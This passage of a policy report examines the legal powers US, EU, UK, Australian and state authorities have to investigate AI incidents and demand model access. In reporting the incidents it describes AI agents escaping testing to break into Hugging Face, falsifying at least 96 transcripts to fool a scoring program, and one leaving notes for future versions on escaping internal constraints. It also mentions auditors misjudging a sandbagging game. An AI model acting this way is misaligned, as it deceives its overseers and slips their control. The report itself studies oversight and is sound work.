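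This seems a reasonable compromise for AI incidents. A victim could use the transcripts to prove what an agent did, while the agency's opinion about the cause stayed out of the trial. However, it may be hard to separate facts from opinions. A transcript is clearly factual, but lawyers could argue either way about an estimate that a scanning tool raised an attack's success rate by 48 percentage points, because that estimate depends on how investigators built the replica and what they counted as success.

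A ban on using the agency's report would also not protect the national security case, because the developer writes that document before any incident. Congress could stop plaintiffs from treating a doubt the developer recorded as an admission of fault, while still allowing penalties for false statements. But a victim might then lose the best evidence that the developer knew of a danger and ignored it. Protecting only the doubts that the developer followed up would be fairer, though courts would have to decide how much follow-up was enough.

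Separating safety investigators from enforcement also encourages candour, since an engineer who admits a mistake to the NTSB isn't talking to the body that writes the rules. But the separation is far from complete. The FAA takes part in the fact-finding, though not in the board's decision on probable cause. Other agencies can question the same witnesses under their own powers, and the U.S. Code requires them and the board to exchange appropriate information. The ban on using board reports covers suits for damages and does not mention criminal trials.

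If the Attorney General finds reasonable signs that somebody intentionally caused an accident through a criminal act, the NTSB must give the FBI priority, although it can continue its own work. This is unusual in aviation, but it would happen more often with AI because many AI incidents will start with an attacker. Under the same rule, the FBI would lead the inquiry into Ortega's spear-phishing case, and the safety investigators might have to wait for the evidence. The rule depends on a person having intended the crime, so it is less clear who should lead when AI agents break into a company without a human attacker. An AI law should settle this in advance.

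Ortega's agency would resemble the NRC more than the NTSB, because it would both investigate failures and order changes. The NRC's inspectors can trigger enforcement, yet plant employees still bring them safety concerns. Employees may fear their employer more than the regulator, and the rule on inspectors' offices requires visual and acoustic privacy. AI researchers might value a similar arrangement after the dismissals at OpenAI.

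The company as a whole has more to fear from an agency that can both investigate and enforce. A nuclear inspector can examine a valve directly, but an AI investigator will often depend on the developer's staff to explain what a log means or how they trained a model. Their candour is therefore especially valuable in AI, which is a good reason to keep investigators separate from enforcers, even if the investigators' recommendations are sometimes ignored as a result.

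### Who can use the access

Ortega does not specify how the agency would acquire the technical skill to investigate. The agency could train its own staff, hire outside evaluators or have the developer's engineers do the work under supervision.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers an example of what training its own staff would involve for an AI regulator. The NRC recruits from the Navy, the nuclear industry and universities, and candidates for resident inspector must satisfy a qualification board of at least three members. Inspectors take a refresher course on their type of reactor every three years. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, but the number of inspectors needed might be manageable. The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors, while placing two at each of six leading AI developers would require only 12. The difficulty would be finding 12 qualified people willing to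 accept a government salary.

Inspectors with legal access can still struggle if they lack enough training. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined how inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention oversaw laboratories' inspections of themselves. Nearly all of the CDC inspectors reported problems caused by unclear requirements or insufficient training.

Outside evaluators could start sooner. The NTSB can hire temporary experts, and a 2003 law lets it skip competitive bidding when bidding would delay an investigation. An AI agency with the same powers could bring in METR or Redwood Research, whose staff already have relevant experience. If the agency paid them and obtained access to the developer's documents and models itself, they would depend less on the developer's goodwill, though they would still need that goodwill for their other work.

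The developer's engineers know the model best, and the agency would probably need them to restore an old version and its harness. Ortega expects developers to contribute their expertise. Under the party system, the agency could use that expertise but would write the test plan, choose who ran each test and have the engineers report to its own investigators. The agency, not the developer, would also decide what to publish.

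The developer would still need protection for its designs. Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB can disclose trade secrets to the public only to protect health and safety, and it must first notify the company and let it comment. The board can also share them with other agencies, congressional committees and courts in some circumstances. For other sensitive material, under the Code of Federal Regulations, companies are to identify privileged content when they submit it, and the board decides whether it needs to publish the material for the investigation.

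The party system may work less well when only one party understands the evidence. After a plane crash, the airline and the engine maker each have an interest in checking the other's explanation. In the port incident, the freight company could challenge a developer that blamed the harness. But neither the freight company nor the port could tell whether the developer's engineers had loaded the right version of the model or changed a setting without telling anyone.

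The agency therefore needs at least a few staff who can compare the model's hash with the one recorded after the incident, repeat a sample of the tests and read the code that produced the results. Outside evaluators could handle more specialised work, such as fine-tuning or studying activations, but even they may be wrong, as the auditors were in the sandbagging game.

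## Legal powers to demand documents and model access

An agency may have staff who can rerun a model and read its logs, but the developer can refuse them access unless the law requires it. Most of the legal powers governments held in late 2026 were designed for obtaining documents. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which expressly lets the European Commission demand access to a model.

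### The European Union's power to test models

Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and track serious incidents. The developer must report these incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate and fine developers began only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

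Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documents that the Act obliges developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline. In the port incident, it could probably obtain the transcripts by arguing that it needed them to check whether the developer had assessed the risk of stolen passwords. It would have a weaker case if it only wanted to know why the agent had used a stolen password.

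Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk that could affect the EU. A risk investigation suits root cause analysis better because the AI Office doesn't have to suspect the developer of breaking the law. The AI Office may begin one after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

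For either purpose, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is broad enough to cover nearly every experiment described above, but Article 92 doesn't mention weights, activations or gradients. A developer could argue that source code means the program that runs the model, not the billions of numbers the program loads.

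Articles 91 and 92 don't require a developer to preserve a snapshot before a request arrives, and they don't mention staff interviews, which METR wanted after the Hugging Face attack. Before requesting access, the AI Office may ask the developer for a "structured dialogue" about its internal testing. This could help the AI Office learn what to ask for, but it could also delay the office's own tests.

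The Commission may appoint experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of any AI developer. METR's staff clearly have the expertise, but a developer that disliked their findings might question their independence, since Wijk and colleagues at METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The Commission could reduce this problem by paying for the computing itself. The Act also requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules on how evaluations work and how it selects the experts.

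Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently withholds documents, gives misleading answers or fails to provide access to its model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

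### Deadlines and exclusions under the AI Act

The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days, but the Code of Practice does. A developer that has signed the code promises to send a first report within these periods after it learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
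- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Even the shortest deadline for the initial report is twice the 24 hours in Ortega's proposal. Developers that haven't signed the code must still report without undue delay, but they can dispute what "undue delay" means.

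The Hugging Face attack would probably fall in the five-day class if the rules covered it. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, reports that OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July. The deadline would then have been 23 or 24 July. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July.

It is less clear whether the rules covered it. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess the systemic risks from developing a model, and the code expects them to manage risks throughout the model's life. The AI Office could start with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, provided OpenAI had already put it on the EU market. Demanding access to the unreleased model that ran the rest would be harder.

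The Act also doesn't affect member states' responsibility for national security, or cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on the seriousness of the harm. If somebody used a commercial chatbot to prepare an attack on a power grid, the AI Office could therefore still investigate the chatbot's developer. It could not use the Act to examine a system that a defence ministry had reserved for its own operations, and it would have no right to a member state's intelligence about the attacker.

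### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

The US government has tested far more unreleased models than one might expect given its legal powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to provide models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they already had.

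Developers sometimes give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) versions of their models with weaker safeguards, so that its staff can look for dangerous abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Investigators would want similar versions after an incident, so CAISI's staff have relevant experience. They may also have tested an earlier version of the model under investigation.

However, as The Next Web explains, the agreements have no basis in statute, and companies can withdraw from them at any time. CAISI has no subpoena power and can't block a release. The agreements also concern testing before release, so a developer could reasonably say that it never promised to help with an investigation. An agency that wanted CAISI's help after an incident would be wise to get the developer's agreement in advance, including on which records and model versions it will keep.

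The White House has not published its separate framework for overseeing the most powerful models. Companies saw a draft and proposed changes. Axios reported that officials showed them the final text at a meeting in early August but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so some people who are supposed to follow the framework rely on memory. The final text had no process for reporting incidents to the public. Sources told Axios they still didn't know who would review models or exactly which models the framework covered.

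Covino and colleagues describe what appears to be the same framework, under Executive Order 14409, as voluntary. They recommend that the government clarify that the framework covers models as soon as a company starts using them internally. If it applied only before a planned release, it would not cover a model that caused harm during testing and never reached the public.

In late September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, together with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. Its voluntary standards commit the companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and to independent auditing, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer,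 said the companies would have to make their commitments more specific.

An auditor's report could help an investigator even if the government had no part in the audit. If the auditor had warned the developer about a weak test environment, an agency could later demand the warning and ask what the developer did about it. But the agency would need a legal power to make an unwilling company hand over the report, and the accord doesn't provide one.

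### Compulsory federal powers

The federal government can force AI companies to restrict access to their models. In June 2026, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to cut off users abroad from two of its models on national security grounds (Fortune, 2026). Restricting access may limit a danger, but it doesn't give investigators the logs or let them rerun the model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, probably has the broadest civil powers to demand evidence. When it suspects an unfair or deceptive practice, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, physical items, written answers and sworn testimony. It can also order companies to file special reports about their business without accusing them of anything. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and a company that disobeys the court risks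 being held in contempt.

A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Singh in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The investigation concerns the dangers their technology may pose to consumers. This focus does not easily cover the Hugging Face attack, in which agents that no consumer was using broke into another company. The FTC would probably have to show that the companies misled customers about safety or exposed people's data.

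The FTC's powers also don't expressly include API access. The FTC can demand existing records and ask the developer to answer questions about them. But restoring an old model, switching off its filters and keeping it running for weeks would require the developer to do new technical work. A court might allow the FTC to demand that work, but the FTC would be more likely to get this kind of access through negotiation or as part of a settlement.

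Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony about subjects on which Congress could legislate. They don't need to suspect a violation, so they can use subpoenas to learn about an industry. A person who refuses to comply may be prosecuted for contempt of Congress and face up to a year in prison, but only if the full House or Senate votes to refer the case and the Justice Department then decides to prosecute. A committee subpoena is much stronger than the letters from Representative Casar and Senator Blumenthal, or the invitation to a hearing that Sam Altman declined.

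In a criminal inquiry, the FBI can also ask a judge for a search warrant. A warrant lets officers seize or copy stored data without the company's agreement, and this could in principle include a model's weights. To get one, they must show probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime. That would be fairly simple if a person had used a model to attack the grid, but if AI agents acted without a human attacker, prosecutors might have trouble identifying anyone who intended the break-in.

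None of these bodies has a general duty to find out why an AI incident happened. Congress has not passed a law on how developers should report incidents, how long an investigation should take or who should conduct it, according to Axios. The White House's Super Intelligence Force issued an instruction in October to disclose incidents immediately, but this doesn't fill that gap.

### Bills that would compel access

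The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further towards compulsory model access than any other bill. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, supply the model's code, training data, weights and training details.

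The demand for weights and training data would settle the main uncertainty in Article 92 of the AI Act. It would also give officials the material Wijk and colleagues lacked when they wanted to know how OpenAI's agents had learned to cooperate. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

The bill is mainly a system for testing models before release, so it wouldn't replace an incident investigator. The department might have a copy of the weights, but it would still need the harness, the transcripts and the exact version that ran during the incident. The penalty applies to deployment, so it might also be less of a deterrent to a developer that kept a model inside its own test environment.

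The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and has not become law. The Next Web reported in May that several other draft bills would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, make its existing model evaluations compulsory and let it impose conditions on a release. An incident investigator would benefit most if Congress added a duty to preserve the model and a right to examine it again after release.

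### Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents.

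These deadlines apply only if an event counts as an incident, and Covino and colleagues think the Hugging Face attack probably didn't under either California's law or Illinois's SB 315. California's definition includes a loss of control over a model, but only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The attack injured nobody, and nothing suggests that the damage came close to $1 billion.

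Another part of the California definition fits better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, but the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw was about fooling a scoring program, not OpenAI's staff. The law also makes an exception for tests designed to bring out deception. That exception might not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Even then, the state would have to connect the false records with a risk of catastrophe.

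SB 53 can therefore apply to a model that is still being tested. The developer must state in its report whether the incident involved internal use, and the largest developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. The law did not cover most of what happened in July because its threshold for harm is high. GovAI's recommendation to cover training and internal use would not help much in California unless the state also required reports of less harmful events.

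Even when a developer must report an incident, the report gives investigators little evidence. SB 53 requires the developer to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it briefly. Covino and colleagues say the three state laws require little more than a summary. In the port incident, California would learn that an agent had stopped the cranes, but it would need a separate legal power to get the transcript or run the model.

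SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit or give assessors a right to enter a developer's premises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. The RAISE Act sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the biggest companies, these fines are far smaller than the EU's.

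### The preservation letter from 15 attorneys general

State attorneys general acted without waiting for new AI laws. On 3 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) led a letter to Sam Altman asking the company to preserve evidence. Attorneys general from 14 other states, including Alabama, Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas, also signed it.

They listed 11 categories of material, including everything about the intrusion and the unreleased model, OpenAI's internal reviews, earlier break-ins, its use of ExploitGym and any staff warnings about safeguards. They also wanted notes that an agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. They warned in the letter that a court could punish the company for losing evidence if the matter led to a lawsuit.

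An agency has to act quickly to get records before they are deleted. If the agents had belonged to a customer whose logs OpenAI kept for 30 days, OpenAI would have started deleting the records of the attack about a week after the letter. The attorneys general could write in time only because Hugging Face had detected the break-in and OpenAI had announced its role.

In their letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve "all materials" about the unreleased model. That would naturally include its weights, but they didn't ask OpenAI to keep the harness, tools and settings together in working order so that the model could be tested. OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted the model. It could satisfy a duty not to destroy the model by keeping an encrypted copy for years, even if investigators couldn't use it.

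The attorneys general also demanded protection for staff who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and asked OpenAI to stop the kind of hacking evaluation that had led to the attack. Their letter did not order OpenAI to hand anything over, but Alabama issued such an order later that month.

### Alabama's subpoena

On 20 August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General began using compulsory powers in an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. The office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contained 16 requests and gave OpenAI 25 days, until 14 September, to respond.

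Alabama's requests are much broader than the agreement that Wijk and colleagues had with OpenAI. The state asked for all documents about the attack and the tests that led to it, every system the agents had used, and the safety measures in place. It also asked for the names of everyone involved in the tests and of every employee who had raised concerns about the safety or security of any model testing. Its request for information about other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models was not limited to the second week of July.

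Several of the instructions given to OpenAI would be useful in any AI investigation. The company had to provide earlier versions of documents as well as final ones, which can show what a company removed from a risk assessment. For any document that had been destroyed, it had to state who was responsible, the date and the reason. Somebody at OpenAI had to swear that the search was complete. The company also had to hand over any relevant material it found after the deadline.

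Alabama asked for "all materials" relating to the unreleased model and defined documents by reference to the federal rules of evidence, whose definition includes numbers recorded in any form. A model's weights are recorded numbers, so a literal reading might cover them, although Alabama didn't mention weights. The office seems unlikely to have intended to demand them, and OpenAI would certainly have fought handing over its most capable model. Alabama also did not ask to use a model through an API.

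The format instructions in Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI show how far the process is from a technical investigation. They required ordinary documents as single-page images, with no more than 1,000 images in each folder. At 500 tokens a page, 1,300 transcripts of 5 million tokens each would become 13 million images in 13,000 folders, which investigators would struggle to use. The subpoena has a separate rule for material in company databases, which OpenAI had to deliver with the database's functions intact. Investigators should use a rule like that for transcripts from the start.

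### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. At the end of that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information.

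About seven weeks later, on 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only in general terms. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

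OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman said the company had dealt constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said that every major AI developer had identified the same problem. No court has decided whether OpenAI's answers were adequate.

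During the inquiry, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to Duball, OpenAI had separately said that it sent notices to 100 outside organisations. The two numbers measure different things, since one loss of control can affect several organisations or none. An investigator would need the underlying list to match them.

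If the state's description is accurate, the state received less useful evidence by using its legal powers than Wijk and colleagues received when OpenAI invited them to investigate. One likely reason is that OpenAI could limit what the outside investigators asked and published, but had no such control over a state that might sue it. A company can be slow to hand over evidence even when a subpoena gives an agency the right to it.

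Under California's Government Code, a state department can subpoena documents, physical items and testimony. If the recipient refuses, the department has to ask a court to order compliance, and the recipient risks contempt only once the court has issued that order. This can take months, and a model may become harder to restore in the meantime, particularly if the developer has replaced the tools around it.

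The lawsuit may give California better access than the subpoenas did. Once a case is under way, the state's civil procedure rules allow each side to inspect, copy, test or sample the other's electronically stored information, whereas investigative subpoenas don't usually mention testing. California could ask to test the unreleased model under this rule. OpenAI would probably object that the model is too dangerous or too secret, and the judge could impose conditions.

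California based its two claims on older, general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It argues that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and endangered anyone with an internet-connected computer. Using these laws avoids the high harm threshold in SB 53, but the case will be about whether OpenAI broke the law, so it may not explain why the agents behaved as they did.

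The requested civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court found one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the two named OpenAI entities would pay $400,000 in total. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. An order to change how it tests models, or to give up the profits from unsafe testing, would probably matter more to OpenAI.

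Fortune reported in June that a group of states had sent OpenAI an earlier subpoena, separate from this investigation, about possible harm to ChatGPT's users. Companies may receive overlapping demands from several offices, each with its own definitions and format. The states would save time by agreeing on one list of records and sharing a few technical experts.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

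The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. No statute entitles it to model access, so after an incident it is in much the same position as CAISI. It may already have good contacts and suitable tests, but a developer can refuse to let it investigate.

British authorities have stronger powers if the incident involves personal data. The Information Commissioner can demand information, enter premises, watch how a company processes data and require it to make staff available for interview. A company that ignores a notice from the Commissioner can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers go further in some respects than Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which don't mention interviews. But the Commissioner would be investigating whether the company had protected people's data, and a cyberattack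 on a crane system might involve hardly any personal data.

The Medicare portal breach in Australia shows that a government relying on data protection law may learn of a breach late. According to International Business Times UK's account of the California complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. TechRadar reported that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach.

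Australian privacy law requires an organisation to notify people after a serious breach of personal information that it holds. In an intrusion like this, that organisation would be the government body running the website, which can't notify anyone until it discovers the breach. The company whose agents broke in may know much sooner, but it doesn't hold the original data. An incident law for AI would therefore need to require the developer to report the breach, as well as the body whose website was breached.

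The Australian privacy commissioner can require people to provide documents and information for an investigation. This power could cover logs held by a foreign developer that does business in Australia, though enforcing the demand abroad would be slower. It wouldn't clearly let the commissioner rerun the agents. Australia might have to ask the developer to cooperate, or rely on tests by American or European authorities.

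### Powers compared

| Power | Who may use it, and when | What it reaches | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission, mainly to check compliance | Documents and other information | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office, if documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk | API access, source code and other technical means; weights not named | The same maximum fine |
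| CAISI agreements | US Commerce Department, before release | Unreleased models, sometimes with reduced safeguards | No legal penalty |
| White House framework and September accord | US government, by agreement with companies | Pre-release review and commitments on internal controls and audits | No legal penalty |
| FTC demand | FTC, mainly over unfair or deceptive practices | Documents, physical items, answers and testimony; API access not named | Court order, then possible contempt |
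| Congressional subpoena | A committee, on a subject for legislation | Documents and testimony | Possible prosecution and up to a year in prison |
| Search warrant | Police or FBI, with probable cause of a crime | Stored data, potentially including weights | Officers can seize the data without consent |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (not law) | US Department of Energy, under a testing programme | Code, training data and weights | At least $1 million a day for deploying without complying |
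| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | State authorities, after an incident above the threshold | Usually little more than a summary | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Attorney general's subpoena | A state, when investigating a possible violation | Documents and information; API access not named in Alabama's | Usually a court order, then possible contempt |
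| Discovery in California's lawsuit | Either side, once the case is under way | Documents and testing of stored electronic information | Court sanctions |
| UK AI Security Institute agreements | The institute, with the developer's consent | Whatever access the developer agrees to give | No legal penalty |
| UK data protection notices | Information Commissioner, if personal data is involved | Information, premises, data processing and staff interviews | Fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher |
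| Australian privacy investigation | Privacy commissioner, over a possible breach of privacy law | Documents and information; API access not named | Legal penalties, though harder to enforce abroad |

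## Risks of giving a government access and ways to limit them

An investigating agency with broad powers would hold unreleased models, company secrets and private conversations. Thieves would want this material, and the government could misuse it.

### Theft and leaks

To test whether a safeguard mattered, investigators have to run the model with that safeguard switched off. Anyone who stole their login could use the same unprotected model. Stolen weights would be worse, because a developer can cancel a login in minutes but can't take back a copied file.

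In August, METR (2026), which holds this kind of access for its own tests, described two attacks on its systems. In March, one of its researchers had put a largely AI-written application online. A flaw silently disabled the login check, and for several days anybody on the internet could use the application. An attacker asked the agent inside it for its API key, then used the key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of computation, the developer had supplied the credits for free, and the key had no spending limit.

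The key gave access only to public models. METR has stricter protections for its keys to unreleased models, hidden reasoning text and models without production safeguards, and this researcher had none of those keys.

In May, that separation nearly failed. Attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer, which contained some sensitive model data that didn't belong there. The attackers probed this entry point in passing. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. This is METR's own account, though outside security consultants helped investigate.

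An agency rerunning an incident would be at least as attractive a target, and a thief's requests would be hard to spot among its thousands of odd ones. The agency should therefore tell the developer in advance how many calls it plans to make. If the port experiments need 200,000 calls, the developer can make the key stop working at 220,000. The drawback is that investigators will have to stop and ask for more calls whenever they need extra runs to follow up a surprising result.

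### Remote access, visits and secure enclaves

| Way of giving access | What it protects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remote API | The weights stay on the developer's servers | A stolen key may work from anywhere, and the developer can see what the agency is testing |
| Work on the developer's premises | Weights, transcripts and training data stay in the building | Visits take time, and the developer controls the machines |
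| Secure enclave | The agency can't copy the weights, and the developer can't read the agency's tests | Nobody has shown that it works for every large model and experiment |
| Copy of the weights at the agency | The developer can't watch or interrupt the tests | Thieves have a second place to steal the model from |

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer that evaluators work on the developer's premises because this gives the most control over who can reach the weights and training data. They thought this wasn't yet feasible as a general rule, since governments may fear that foreign evaluators will spy on them and no international body exists to send inspectors. These obstacles are serious for the EU's AI Office or an Australian regulator, but much less so for an American agency investigating an American company. Wijk and colleagues have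 since shown at OpenAI that visits can work when the company agrees.

For remote access, Tlaie and Farrell rate threats by the attacker's resources and the deliberate effort required. State espionage ranks highest on both scales, and accidentally posting an API key ranks lowest. METR's loss in March began with a faulty application, which is near the bottom of both scales. An agency that prepared only for foreign spies could easily miss a mistake like this.

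A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep both sides' material private, but in March 2025 they didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. A very capable attacker might also learn something from a machine's power use or timing. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, was much further from practical use with modern language models.

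For now, it would make sense for the agency to do most reruns through a remote API and to visit the developer for work on weights, raw transcripts and training data. If the agency suspects that the developer is watching its tests to prepare a defence, it can mix in decoy experiments, although these also cost money.

### Trade secrets and redaction

A developer's competitors could learn a lot from its training methods, so the law has to limit what officials pass on. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps to apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code, with exceptions such as when somebody reveals wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

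The duty to delete data makes theft less harmful, but it can also prevent anyone from checking the investigation later. If the AI Office deleted its transcripts of the port incident and the same fault appeared two years later, new investigators couldn't compare the two incidents. The office could reduce this problem by leaving a sealed copy with the developer and keeping only the hashes.

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's secrets unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders face up to a year in prison and mandatory dismissal. The Act doesn't generally cover state officials or ordinary contractors, so California's investigators work under other rules, and outside evaluators need to be bound to secrecy by contract. Tlaie and Farrell recommend non-disclosure clauses with clear penalties and time limits, but warn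 that these must not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

Somebody must also decide what to remove from the published report. OpenAI had this power over the report by Wijk and colleagues, and a company in that position can hide embarrassing facts along with real secrets. If an agency decides instead, it may fail to remove a valuable secret because it doesn't recognise it.

The developer should therefore mark what it wants removed from the report and give a reason for each item, and the agency should decide. The developer could then have, say, ten days to ask a judge to block publication. In the port incident, the developer could reasonably keep the model's design secret, but not the fact that training had rewarded the model for using other people's passwords, because readers would misunderstand the cause without that fact. When the agency removes something, it should mark the gap and say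 what kind of information is missing. This procedure would delay some reports, but publishing a secret by mistake can't be undone.

### Users' conversations

Incident records can include the words of people who had nothing to do with the incident. The port agent read the freight company's email, so its transcript may contain messages from customers and staff. An agency that wanted to know who else had used a jailbreak might ask to search millions of conversations.

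The Stored Communications Act limits what companies that carry, store or process communications for the public may give the government. Investigators can use a subpoena to get basic account details, such as a name and means of payment. They need a court order based on specific facts for most other records about an account, and generally a warrant for the contents of messages. The text of the Act still allows a subpoena for some older contents if the user receives notice, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the government needs a warrant for email. Congress passed the Act in 1986, and how it applies to chatbots isn't settled. A careful agency would assume that prompts and answers have the same protection as email.

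An agency can issue a subpoena by itself, but a judge must approve a warrant in advance, based on probable cause and a description of the search. A safety agency without criminal powers therefore couldn't get a warrant. In Ortega's spear-phishing example, the agency obtains the attacker's complete log, but under current law it might have to rely on the FBI's warrant. The developer could hand over the log without one only under an exception, such as the one for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. For the port incident, the freight company could consent to the release of its own records. Records of a developer's internal tests, like those behind the Hugging Face attack, seldom raise this problem because no customer wrote the prompts.

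The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, also limits administrative demands. Since a 1950 Supreme Court decision, courts have asked whether the agency has authority for its inquiry, whether the demand is definite enough and whether the material is reasonably relevant. An agency can easily pass this test. The recipient must normally have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty. These protections mostly help the developer, and the users whose conversations are at stake may never hear about the demand.

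Under older decisions, people had little constitutional protection for information they had given to a company. In 2018, however, the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location. Months of chatbot conversations can reveal at least as much, so courts might well treat them the same way.

An agency can avoid many of these problems by asking for less information. If it wants to know how often a jailbreak worked, a count may be enough. If it needs the text, the developer can run the search and hand over only the matches, with codes in place of names. Each person should have the same code throughout, because the port investigators have to see that the password belonged to someone other than the manager. The agency still has to trust the developer's search, but it could check the search by creating test conversations beforehand and seeing whether the developer finds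 them.

### The directive on Claude Fable 5

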